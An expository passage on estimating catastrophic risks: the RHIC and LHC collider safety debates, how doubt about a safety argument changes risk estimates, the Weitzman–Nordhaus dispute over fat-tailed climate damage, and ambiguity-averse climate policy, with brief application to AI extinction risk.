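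The first version of the Brookhaven review described an upper limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the risk as "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticism, Jaffe and colleagues removed the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. They also refined the calculation, but the limit was still about 1 in 100,000 on their most cautious assumptions, which corresponds to 60,000 expected deaths. De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply such a limit by the world's population.

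Kent's figure of 120 deaths is an upper limit, the most that the astronomical evidence fails to rule out. De Rújula would have been right if Kent had offered it as an estimate, but Kent stressed that a limit is not an estimate, and that the true risk was exactly zero if current theory was correct. He proposed asking whether people would go ahead if they knew that the risk was as high as the limit. If they would not, the case for safety has to rest on more than the limit. Jaffe and colleagues said that theirs rested on basic physics, and that no limit is possible "if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions".

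Kent derived an acceptable risk from British rules on nuclear waste, which do not tolerate a yearly risk above 1 in a million of killing about five people. Scaling that limit to the world's population gives a maximum extinction risk of roughly 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or 10⁻²² if future generations count. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven had discussed a much looser standard, under which an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is smaller than the risk from asteroids, about 1 in a billion a year. Kent objected that an industry that killed 10,000 bystanders a year could not excuse itself by pointing out that far more people die of natural causes.

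### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, raised a different fear, that its proton collisions might create microscopic black holes if space has extra dimensions, as some theories propose. CERN's own safety review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), estimated that cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth had already been equivalent to 100,000 complete LHC programmes, and those across the visible universe to 10³¹.

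The difference between fast and slow products also matters here, and Giddings and Mangano (2008) tried to address it in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. They gave a series of arguments, each needed only if the previous one fails.

1. Such small black holes should evaporate almost instantly, by a process that Stephen Hawking predicted.
2. If they don't evaporate, many should carry an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged black holes too, and the charge would have stopped them inside the Earth, which has survived them for billions of years.
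3. If they also lose their charge, those from cosmic rays could pass straight through the Earth, while a slow one from the LHC might stay. How fast it grew would depend on the distance at which the extra dimensions stop affecting gravity. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, the Sun would die before the black hole did any harm. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, stars dense enough to stop even fast ones. Astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

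The two ranges in the last step overlap, so together they cover every distance. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". They published no probability, but *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference.

### If the safety argument is wrong

A figure like that is the probability of disaster if the argument for it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, wrote X for the catastrophe and A for the soundness of the argument, and applied a standard rule of probability:

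P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The overall probability is then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. With 8 billion people alive, expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000. Almost all of the total comes from the second term, so a more impressive claim would hardly help. If the report had said 10⁻⁴⁰, the reader's answer would still be one in a million.

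One objection is that doubt about an argument could lower the estimate as easily as raise it. Ord and colleagues agreed that this is true in general, but an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion. They also applied the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the reader should accept the report's figure, the estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure.

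### How often arguments fail

Kent had already warned in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) that even a one in a million chance of error is "alarmingly high" when the Earth is at stake. Ord and colleagues collected evidence that errors are far more common than that. Journals retract about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggests they would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. Hospital staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

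Experts have also made larger mistakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it was 15 because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age, 20 to 40 million years, was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats the Earth.

Measurements in physics show a similar pattern. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, compared 41,000 published measurements with others of the same quantities. If the stated uncertainties were right and errors followed a normal curve, two results would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty about once in 1.8 million comparisons. In particle physics, 2.4% of comparisons differed by that much, about 40,000 times the expected rate. Measurement errors are different from failed safety arguments,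 but they are a reason to distrust very small probabilities even in a careful science.

The safety case for RHIC also had problems. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the paper by Dar and colleagues, so a 1-in-10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Five years after the collider started running, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* that observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such catastrophes are rare. They used the Earth's late formation to argue that natural catastrophes of this kind destroy a given planet less than once in a billion years, and put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² a year.

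In *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom*, Kent found a "fundamental error" in this correction too. He pointed out that the date of the Earth's formation gives no evidence about catastrophes that can strike only after a planet exists. In their extended version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent and others for spotting loopholes. They use the formation date only for a collapse of empty space itself, and rely on the survival of other planets and of very old stars for the other dangers.

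### Doubt can also lower an estimate

Suppose now that someone argues for a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe. A reader thinks the argument is as likely as not to be flawed, and would put the risk at 0.1% without it. The formula gives

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 0.1% = 5.05%

Doubt about an argument moves the risk estimate towards the fallback, which is the risk if the argument fails. This works much like shrinkage, with the fallback in place of the prior. Doubt usually raises tiny estimates and lowers large ones, but the direction depends on whether the fallback is above or below the estimate. For example, if an argument for a 10% risk of AI catastrophe has overlooked some ways one could happen, the fallback might be 20%. A 50% chance that the argument fails would then raise the estimate to 15%.

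Doubt about an argument can also raise a tiny probability by a much larger factor than it lowers a large one. A one in a thousand chance that the argument was flawed multiplied the collider estimate by a thousand, while a 50% chance only about halved the AI estimate, to 5.05%, which still means about 400 million expected deaths. To bring 10% down by a factor of a thousand, the reader would have to be at least 99.9% sure that the argument was flawed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes claimed probabilities of disaster from AI as "very far from tiny", so a critic has to do more than show that the arguments for them may well be wrong.

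### Choosing the fallback

The method's weak point is the fallback, the risk that applies if the model is wrong. It can't be calculated from the model, and the answer in the collider example depends almost entirely on it. The table keeps the claimed risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand.

| Risk if the argument is flawed | Overall risk | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
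| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 | about 800,000 |
| 0.1% | about 1 in a million | about 8,000 |
| 1 in a million | about 2 in a billion | about 16 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 8 |

Ord and colleagues admitted that nobody has much idea what probability of disaster to assume for the LHC if the safety argument is flawed. They supposed that society would accept up to 1,000 expected deaths and that the argument had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious flaw. This fallback probability would then have to be below 0.15%, which they thought too bold to assume without further argument.

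Physicists can answer that a mistake in a proof of safety does not create a danger. Even if Giddings and Mangano had miscalculated the fate of white dwarfs, black holes from the LHC could destroy the Earth only if the collider produced them, they did not evaporate, and they lost their charge. Jaffe and colleagues similarly argued that the assumptions under which the astronomical limits fail do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

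The fallback also depends on what counts as a flaw. If any slip counts, flaws are common but mostly harmless, so the fallback should be very low. If only mistakes that overturn the conclusion count, flaws are much rarer but the fallback is higher. Combining the error rate from drug charts with the fallback for a complete failure of physics mixes the two definitions and overstates the risk.

Critics also worried that the formula would forbid dropping a pencil, because nobody can prove it is safe. Ord and colleagues replied that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel. This reply does not extend to the colliders, because physicists had described a mechanism by which they might cause a disaster.

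A second argument helps if it is independent of the first. Suppose each has a one in a thousand chance of failing, and the chance of disaster if both fail is 0.1%. Both fail one time in a million, which adds one in a billion to the risk. But if the second fails in a tenth of the cases where the first does, perhaps because they share an assumption, they add one in 10 million. Kent warned that the theoretical and astronomical arguments about RHIC were not independent, because the astronomical limits also relied on theory. The people making the arguments may not be independent either. Four of the five people who wrote CERN's 2008 review worked there, and one of them, Mangano, also co-wrote the black-hole study. Kent recommended appointing people to look for flaws, as did Ord and colleagues.

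Another way to choose the fallback is to use background rates. If natural processes destroy planets less than once in a billion years, and cause the dangerous collisions at least a thousand times as often as a collider does, the collider's risk is below 10⁻¹² a year, whatever strangelets are like. The factor of a thousand is the doubtful step. Kent noted that it falls to ten on the most cautious assumptions of Jaffe and colleagues.

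The colliders' own record adds little evidence about the risk. RHIC ran from 2000 until February 2026, according to Brookhaven National Laboratory's *A Smashing Success* (2026), and made more than 300 trillion collisions, as the radio station WSHU (2026) reported. But someone who put the risk at one in a million and someone who put it at one in a billion would both have expected the Earth to survive, so its survival hardly helps to choose between the two estimates. The LHC's data are more informative about whether it can make black holes at all. The CMS Collaboration's *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (2026) used collisions at 13 trillion electronvolts to rule out black holes lighter than 8.4 to 11.4 trillion electronvolts in several models with extra dimensions. However, such searches look for particles from decaying black holes, and only a black hole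 that did not decay could threaten the Earth.

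## Weitzman and Nordhaus on extreme climate damage

Everyone in the collider debate agreed that the harm would be the destruction of the Earth, and argued about its probability. In the economics of climate change, the size of the worst harm is uncertain too. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that, under certain assumptions, very unlikely catastrophes outweigh everything else in an expected-harm calculation, and there is no upper limit on what people should pay to protect the future. He called this result the dismal theorem. William Nordhaus, the Yale economist who built the climate model DICE, replied that the assumptions were too special to support such a conclusion.

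### An unknown spread

Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, began with uncertainty about how widely outcomes can vary. Suppose a forecast of warming follows a normal curve with a known centre and a standard deviation that is equally likely to be 1°C or 3°C. An analyst who uses the average, 2°C, will put the chance of warming more than 8°C above the central forecast at about 1 in 32,000. But the chance is about 1 in 260 if the standard deviation is 3°C, and practically zero if it is 1°C. The correct figure is the average of these two chances, about 1 in 520, which is about 60 times the analyst's estimate.

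The analyst still uses the mean probability, as Howard's result requires. But uncertainty about the spread raises that mean, because a wider spread increases the chance of an extreme outcome far more than a narrower one reduces it.

Weitzman's analyst, by contrast, doesn't know the standard deviation, which could be any positive number, and has to infer it from a limited set of observations. Averaging over all the possible standard deviations turns the normal curve into Student's t distribution, which has a similar bell shape in the middle but fat tails. More data make the tails thinner, but no finite amount makes them as thin as those of the normal curve. Most observations fall near the middle, so even a long record contains little information about the extremes.

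### Why the largest possible loss can decide the answer

A simpler example shows what a fat tail does to an average. Suppose that a loss is always at least 1, and that the chance of its exceeding x is

P(loss > x) = x^(−a)

Suppose the probability of a loss greater than x is x^(−a) for any x of at least 1, so that a smaller a means a fatter tail. Suppose also that any loss above a cap counts as equal to the cap. The expected loss is then 2 × √cap − 1 if a is 0.5, and 2 − 1/cap if a is 2.

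| a | Chance of a loss above 10,000 | Expected loss with a cap of 10,000 | Expected loss with a cap of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 in 100 | 199 | 1,999 |
| 1.1 | 1 in 25,000 | 7.0 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 million | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The analyst can ignore the cap when a is 2, but when a is 0.5 the expected loss depends largely on the cap, and data may not help in choosing it. A record of 100 such losses has a 37% chance of containing none above 10,000. The record would then be the same under either cap, though one cap gives an expected loss ten times as large as the other.

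Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, calls a case like the top row strong tail dominance, because the expected loss keeps changing as the analyst includes rarer and rarer events. He calls a case like the middle row weak tail dominance, because the tail still matters but the expected loss approaches a limit, here 11.

### From fat tails to an unlimited price

Weitzman combined the fat tail with constant relative risk aversion, a standard assumption about how people value consumption. It implies that each halving of consumption multiplies the value of one extra unit by the same factor. If the coefficient of risk aversion is 2, which Weitzman considered plausible, the factor is four. Someone living on 1% of today's consumption would then value an extra unit 10,000 times as much as people do today, and this value grows without limit as consumption approaches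 zero.

He then asked how much consumption people should give up now so that people about two centuries from now have one more unit for certain. With today's consumption set at 1, the answer is

M = β × E[C^(−η)]

where C is future consumption after climate damage, η is the coefficient of risk aversion and β is the discount on future wellbeing.

Weitzman's model treats the logarithm of consumption as uncertain. Each time the logarithm falls by 1, consumption falls to about 37% of its previous level. The next table uses η = 2 and compares a normal distribution with a Student's t distribution with ten degrees of freedom. Both are centred on today's consumption and have a scale of 1. The last two columns multiply the value of an extra unit of consumption at each outcome by that outcome's likelihood relative to the central one.

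| Fall in the logarithm | Share of consumption left | Value of an extra unit | Value × likelihood, normal | Value × likelihood, Student's t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1/148 | 22,000 | 0.08 | 22 |
| 10 | 1/22,000 | 490 million | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 900 |
| 20 | 1/490 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷⁰ | 320 million |

Under the normal curve, the worst outcomes become unlikely so quickly that they add almost nothing to M. Under Student's t, the value of an extra unit grows faster than the likelihood falls, so worse outcomes add more and M is infinite. M stays infinite for any finite number of observations. Weitzman also showed that the original curve need not be normal. It can even have strict limits, as long as the distance between them is unknown.

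### A floor under consumption

The bottom row of the table describes people living on a 490-millionth of today's consumption, which is impossible. Weitzman therefore introduced a floor, a level of consumption below which people die. He based it on the value of a statistical life, which economists estimate from the amounts people accept or pay for small changes in their risk of death. His parameter, λ, plays the same role for a catastrophe that ends civilisation. When the coefficient of risk aversion is 2,

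floor = 1 ÷ (1 + λ)

Estimates for individuals suggest that a life is worth roughly 100 times a person's yearly consumption. Setting λ at 100 puts the floor at about 1% of today's consumption, where an extra unit of consumption is worth about 10,000 times as much as it is today. Weitzman thought the value for civilisation was presumably much higher. Setting λ at 1,000 puts the floor at 0.1%, where an extra unit is worth about a million times as much as it is today.

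With the floor in place, M is finite, but by the dismal theorem it grows without limit as λ grows, however much data there are. In Weitzman's example, λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life. People should then be willing to give up as much as 83% of their consumption to avoid it. In his model the share is qλ ÷ (1 + qλ), where q is the probability of the catastrophe, so if λ were 100 it would be 33%. Weitzman doubted that anyone could estimate λ to better than a factor of ten.

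Weitzman concluded that, other things being equal, the vaguer the probability of an extreme event, the more important it is not to ignore it. Ellsberg needed a special rule to give extra weight to bad outcomes with unknown odds. Weitzman suggested that such a rule may be unnecessary for open-ended catastrophes, because ordinary expected utility already gives them that weight.

### The probability of extreme warming

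Weitzman took his figures from 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the likely range at 2°C to 4.5°C. By averaging the studies, Weitzman estimated about a 5% chance that climate sensitivity is above 7°C and a 1% chance that it is above 10°C.

He then allowed for greenhouse gases that the warming itself would release, for instance from thawing permafrost. The formula he used was

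sensitivity = 1.2°C ÷ (1 − g)

where g is the strength of the feedbacks. One study suggested that these releases would add 0.067 to g. This raises a sensitivity of 3°C only to 3.6°C, but it raises one of 10°C to 22.6°C, because g is already close to 1. After rounding, Weitzman put the chance of more than 10°C of warming at about 5%, and of more than 20°C at about 1%, within two centuries or so, if governments tightened their policies only gradually. He called these "wildly uncertain, unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

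Estimates of climate sensitivity have since moved lower. Dethier notes in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that the IPCC, in its 2021 report, put the top of the "very likely" range at 5°C, though with less confidence than it had in the bottom of the range.

### Nordhaus's objections

Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, granted that Weitzman had made an important point about choosing probability distributions, but argued that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. The result is infinite only if the value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail of the distribution is fat enough that probabilities fall more slowly than that value rises.

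In his 2010 paper, Nordhaus tested the second condition on economic collapses, using data on 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per person fell by at least 15% in 11% of the ten-year periods, and by more than half in about 1%. He estimated a tail parameter between about 2.3 and 4.5, depending on the sample, with lower values meaning fatter tails. With a parameter of 3, the theorem would hold only if the coefficient of risk aversion were at least 4, which is twice Weitzman's figure and higher than economists normally observe.

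These data are reassuring about wars and depressions, but less so about a worldwide catastrophe, because a country whose economy collapses can still trade with its neighbours and receive aid. The most extreme part of the sample came from a single country, Liberia.

Nordhaus also drew out an absurd implication of treating zero consumption as infinitely bad. Suppose an asteroid might hit the Earth and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. On this view, people should pay that amount however small the chance of a collision, even if it is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Similar reasoning would justify unlimited spending to prevent any conceivable catastrophe. Nordhaus proposed treating zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad, which is a form of the bounded utility that also stops Pascal's mugging.

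The asteroid example defeats the infinite version of the theorem but not the version with a floor. If λ is 1,000 and the chance of a collision is 1 in 10 billion, Weitzman's formula justifies spending only about a ten-millionth of consumption. Both economists therefore accept a finite value for the worst outcome. They still disagree about whether anyone can say how large that value is, and whether it matters at realistic probabilities.

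Nordhaus also objected that the theorem contains no policies. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, their fat tail would make no difference to what anyone should do. He also tried to set an upper limit on possible warming, using 400,000 years of data from Antarctic ice. Past temperatures and carbon dioxide levels rose and fell together, but each affected the other, so the link between them overstates the warming effect of the gas. Nordhaus therefore treated the estimate from this link as an upper bound and suggested ruling out a climate sensitivity above about 12°C.

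Finally, Nordhaus objected to the way Weitzman combined the 22 studies. When studies are independent, pooling their evidence gives a narrower range than averaging their extremes. In Nordhaus's example, with 10 observations in one study and 10,000 in another, averaging the extremes makes the margin of error about 18 times too wide. Weitzman (2009), in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique*, answered that the climate studies are different models built with different methods, so one cannot treat them as repeated measurements with a single correct model. He added that even if the objection cut a 5% chance to 2%, the figure would still be disturbing. He also pointed out that Nordhaus used constant relative risk aversion in all his models.

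### Weitzman's reply

Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, was mainly concerned that results depend on choices the evidence cannot settle, and called infinity "a side show". To show this dependence, he fitted two curves, one fat-tailed and one normal, to the upper half of the range for climate sensitivity. Both give a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C.

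| Climate sensitivity of at least | Fat-tailed curve | Normal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | about 1 in 1.4 million |
| 12°C | 0.8% | about 1 in 3 billion |

The curves agree where there is most evidence, but at 10°C one probability is 20,000 times the other.

Damage estimates are just as unreliable. Extending DICE's damage formula to 10°C of warming gives a loss of only 19% of world output. If the economy would otherwise grow by 2% a year for two centuries, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman cited research suggesting that with 11°C to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where the heat could sometimes kill a person within about six hours. He acknowledged that Nordhaus had never meant the formula to cover such temperatures.

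Weitzman also gave an example in which the answer is finite but large. Americans' choices imply that a statistical life is worth about $10 million, or 200 years of average income. He supposed that warming of 10°C would mean the death of humanity, and that greenhouse gases at 800 parts per million would give a 1-in-20 chance of it. A person should then be willing to pay about ten years' income to avoid the risk. Under the normal curve, the chance falls to 0.64% and the payment falls to about 1.3 years' income. Weitzman called the calculation "extraordinarily nonrobust".

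He then imagined a policymaker who thinks that a fat-tailed model and a thin-tailed one are equally likely to be right. The policymaker should not simply average the two recommendations, because the consequences are so unequal. With losses capped at 1 million, for example, the expected loss is 1,999 if a is 0.5 and 2 if a is 2, so someone who gives each an even chance should expect a loss of about 1,000. They would have to be 99.95% sure that the tail is thin for the expected loss to fall to 3.

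### Which criticisms succeed

In *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, Millner (2013) sorted the criticisms into three groups and concluded that only those about utility succeed.

The first group holds that the theorem is irrelevant to policy. They argue that even if the first unit of consumption sent to the future has infinite value, it does not follow that people today should give up everything, because once people in the future are certain to have something, the value of giving them more is finite. Similarly, a person dying of thirst might pay almost anything for one cup of water but much less for the tenth. Antony Millner, an economist at the London School of Economics, agreed that this argument holds in Weitzman's original model. But the model assumes that people today can send consumption two centuries ahead with certainty, whereas cutting emissions only makes disaster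 less likely.

He therefore worked out when the benefit of cutting emissions is finite. If the probability of a temperature T falls as T^(−g) and consumption falls as T^(−γ), the condition is

g > 1 + γ × (η − 1)

If γ is 2, as in DICE, and g is 2, as in a simple model of climate feedbacks, the coefficient of risk aversion η has to be below 1.5 to avoid the theorem's result. With the steeper damage that Weitzman proposed elsewhere, η has to be below 1.15. Ordinary levels of risk aversion are higher, so the theorem can apply to policy.

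Critics in the second group deny that the tails are fat. Millner agreed that Weitzman's statistical argument depends on how one represents complete ignorance about the spread, and that another standard method produces thin tails. Warming by any given date may also be physically limited, because the higher the climate sensitivity, the longer the planet takes to reach its final temperature.

This does not put a limit on the damage, however. Under the usual formulas, people still have something to consume even when the average temperature reaches the boiling point of blood. If consumption instead falls to zero at a temperature the planet could reach, even a tiny chance of getting there makes the expected loss infinite when the coefficient of risk aversion is 1 or more, whether or not the distribution has a fat tail.

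The criticism of the utility function still holds because nothing requires people to treat zero consumption as infinitely bad. Millner proposed a function that adds a small amount to actual consumption, so the value of an extra unit stays finite even at zero consumption. Raising this added amount from 0.001 to 1 lowers Weitzman's price M by a factor of about 100 million, but raising it further hardly changes the result.

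Choosing the function is then an ethical question as well as an empirical one. Millner showed that adding up the preferences of many people can make a catastrophe infinitely bad for society even if it is only finitely bad for each person, because a few extremely cautious people can dominate the total. He also objected that Weitzman's model measures only average wellbeing and so leaves out changes in population, even though people die as consumption approaches zero. Millner preferred to value each life by how far its wellbeing exceeds a fixed level. This usually gives catastrophes less weight, because fewer people are alive to experience the worst conditions.

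### What carries over to AI

Both economists mentioned AI. Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among the few catastrophes that might compare with climate change, and Nordhaus included "robotic enslavement" among possible extreme events. Weitzman found climate change more worrying than the others, though he admitted this might be "little more than raw intuition". He argued that existing knowledge gives some of the other risks thinner tails. For example, astronomers can track asteroids, and countless genetic changes have occurred in nature without producing an organism that overruns the planet. There is no comparable record for AI systems more capable than people, so by Weitzman's reasoning the risk from them should have a fat tail.

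But the loss to people now alive can't exceed extinction, or about 8 billion deaths. If deaths from an AI disaster followed the curve with a = 0.5, the expected number would be about 180,000, and half of that would come from a 1-in-90,000 chance of extinction. If a were 2, the expected number would be 2 deaths.

The sizes of AI disasters may not follow a single curve. A system that people can still control might cause accidents of ordinary size, while one that escapes control might kill everyone, with little in between. People could then learn almost nothing about the chance of extinction from records of small accidents, and would have to estimate it directly, as they do when they give a p(doom) for extinction.

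They also have to decide how bad the capped outcome is. Weitzman's formula shows how this choice interacts with the probability. The table gives the largest share of consumption that people in his model would give up to eliminate a risk of extinction.

| Probability of extinction | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 91% |
| 10% | 91% | 99% |

Only the product of the probability and λ matters, so a tenfold error in either has the same effect. A λ of 100 treats extinction roughly as the sum of everyone's individual deaths. People who also care about future generations, or about the survival of civilisation, would choose a higher λ. Neither value fits a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

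Discounting the future makes less difference for AI than for climate change. At 3% a year, a loss two centuries away counts for less than 0.3% of the same loss today, while a loss ten years away still counts for 74%.

The dispute about how much probability to place at the cap is partly about method. Dethier argues that Weitzman and Nordhaus agreed on most of the evidence, including that nobody knows how unlikely the worst outcomes are. Nordhaus thought that economists should leave such outcomes out of their models until they can estimate the probabilities. Weitzman replied that this amounts to setting the probabilities to zero. For AI, the evidence falls far short of justifying a probability of zero, but it does not show which positive number to use.

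Dethier adds that whichever method people choose, they should apply it to every danger. Counting speculative catastrophes from climate change but not from AI would make climate policy look better than it is, because preventing a disaster in 200 years is worth less if something else is likely to destroy civilisation first. If AI had a 50% chance of doing so, preventing the disaster would be worth about half as much.

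## Choosing a climate policy when the models disagree

Weitzman and Nordhaus disagreed about how to combine 22 studies of climate sensitivity. A government setting a carbon tax has a larger version of the same problem. It needs models of the climate, the damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions, and experts disagree about all three. Heal and Millner (2013) argue in *Uncertainty and Decision in Climate Change Economics* that people cannot readily express this uncertainty as probabilities, which makes it ambiguity rather than ordinary risk.

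A planner could give each model a weight and treat the weighted average as a single forecast. Howard's result about the mean supports this if the weights are real probabilities. Millner, Dietz and Heal (2013), in *Scientific Ambiguity and Climate Policy*, doubted that they are. They used 20 published probability distributions for climate sensitivity, which differ a good deal in the probability of extreme warming. The studies behind these distributions are not independent, and researchers already used the historical temperature record to produce the estimates, so nobody can use it again to find out which is best. Giving each study an equal weight of 5% would therefore be arbitrary.

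Some economists keep the weights but penalise policies whose results depend heavily on which model is right. Other analysts use no weights and look for a policy that performs acceptably under all the models.

### Giving extra weight to the worse model

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, proposed a rule of the first kind. A planner who follows it gives each policy the score

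score = Σ p_m × φ(EU_m)

where the sum runs over the models. EU_m is the policy's expected utility if model m is right, p_m is the weight on that model, and φ is an increasing function. If φ is a straight line, the planner ranks policies by the ordinary weighted average. If φ is concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply, a loss under a bad model matters more than an equal gain under a good one. The set of models and their weights describe how ambiguous the situation is, while the curvature of φ describes how much the planner dislikes ambiguity. Klibanoff and colleagues regard this separation as a key feature of their approach.

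Suppose that two models are equally likely, and that present policy has an expected utility of −1 under one and −9 under the other. The ordinary average is −5. Now let the planner use the exponential function

φ(x) = −e^(−0.2x)

The scores under the two models are then −1.22 and −6.05, which average −3.64. A policy that gave −6.45 for certain would also score −3.64, so this planner would accept any policy that does better than −6.45 under both models, even if its average is below −5.

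The planner judges small changes by the slope of φ, which is almost five times as steep at −9 as at −1. A small gain under the worse model is therefore worth almost five times the same gain under the better one. With ordinary averaging, the worse model would have to be about 83% likely to justify the same choices about small changes. The planner still believes that the models are equally likely. The 83% figure depends on the policy, and would fall to 69% if cutting emissions changed the utilities to −3 and −7.

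The coefficient in φ, here 0.2, measures the planner's aversion to ambiguity.

| Coefficient | Effective weight on the worse model | Value of present policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −5.0 |
| 0.02 | 54% | −5.2 |
| 0.2 | 83% | −6.5 |
| 1 | 99.97% | −8.3 |

As the coefficient grows, the rule approaches maximin expected value, under which only the worst model counts.

A defender of averaging can object, as critics did to Ellsberg, that the average already includes the bad model at its proper weight. Millner and colleagues reply that there is no proper weight, because the weights between studies are largely arbitrary, whereas the probabilities within each study come from comparing a model with data. A policymaker may reasonably prefer policies whose results depend less on arbitrary numbers. This is a reason for some curvature in φ, but not for any particular amount, and the table shows that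 the amount matters a great deal.

### Robust control

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent instead considered a planner who suspects that the baseline model is wrong but cannot list the ways in which it might be. The planner imagines an opponent who changes the model to do the most harm, subject to a penalty that grows as the altered model moves away from the baseline. The penalty uses relative entropy, a measure of how different two probability distributions are, which is small when they would be hard to tell apart from data. The planner then chooses the policy that does best against this opponent. This method is called robust control, a name borrowed from engineering.

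The penalty for distorting the baseline model reflects how confident the planner is in it. When the penalty is high, the opponent changes little and the planner mostly trusts the model, whereas a low penalty leads the planner to prepare for something much worse.

Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2020) explain in *Pricing Uncertainty Induced by Climate Change* how this method relates to smooth ambiguity. In the two-model example, suppose the opponent chooses the weight on the worse model and incurs a penalty of 5 times the relative entropy between that choice and even odds. The most damaging choice is again 83%. It lowers expected utility to −7.66, and adding the penalty of 1.20 gives −6.45, the same value that the exponential function gave. The multiplier of 5 is 1 divided by the coefficient of 0.2.

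Millner and colleagues criticise robust control for assuming the most extreme aversion to ambiguity. Jensen and Traeger (2022), in *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, also treat it as the limit in which ambiguity aversion becomes infinite. This description is right when the planner's hypothetical opponent can choose any model from a fixed set without penalty. When distortions are penalised, the planner can be more moderate, but how much more depends on the size of the penalty, which somebody still has to choose.

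### How much the carbon price rises

Economists usually express the effect of ambiguity aversion as a change in the social cost of carbon, which is the harm, in today's money, from emitting one more ton. An ideal carbon tax would equal this cost. Estimates of how much ambiguity aversion adds range from almost nothing to about half of the total.

Barnett and colleagues calculated that ambiguity between models accounted for roughly half of the social cost of carbon. Their planner was unsure how much warming each ton of carbon causes and gave equal weight to a low and a high estimate of the damage, but the resulting emissions and carbon price were close to those of a planner who was certain of the high estimate. Their method, from *Aversion to ambiguity and model misspecification in dynamic stochastic environments* (Hansen and Miao, 2018), can also account for the possibility that all the models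 are flawed, but they left that out of these calculations.

They also tried a version in which warming slows economic growth. A planner without ambiguity aversion would put the social cost at $240 per ton of carbon and allow 2.4 billion tons of emissions a year, about a quarter of what the world emits from fossil fuels now. With ambiguity aversion, the planner would put the cost at $411 and allow 1.4 billion tons. Barnett and colleagues warn that their growth estimates rely on evidence from poor tropical countries and may overstate the damage elsewhere. The size of the increase also depends partly on the strength of ambiguity aversion, which they chose for illustration.

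Millner and colleagues found that the effect of ambiguity aversion depends on the damage formula. They gave each of their 20 distributions the same weight and put them into DICE, Nordhaus's model. They compared business as usual with a policy designed to keep carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level, and expressed the policy's benefit as a permanent percentage rise in consumption. Ambiguity aversion hardly mattered with DICE's own formula, which gives a loss of 6.5% of output at 5°C of warming. A steeper formula from Weitzman gives the same loss as DICE at 2.5°C but 25% at 5°C. With this formula and a low discount rate, the benefit was about 20% without ambiguity aversion and about 45% with it. The 45% figure uses a coefficient of ambiguity aversion at the top of the range that other economists had inferred from experiments.

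The damage formula matters this much because the 20 distributions differ mainly in their tails. If 5°C of warming would do only moderate damage, it matters little which study is right about its probability. Ambiguity aversion changes the planner's choice only if the models disagree and some of them imply a serious loss.

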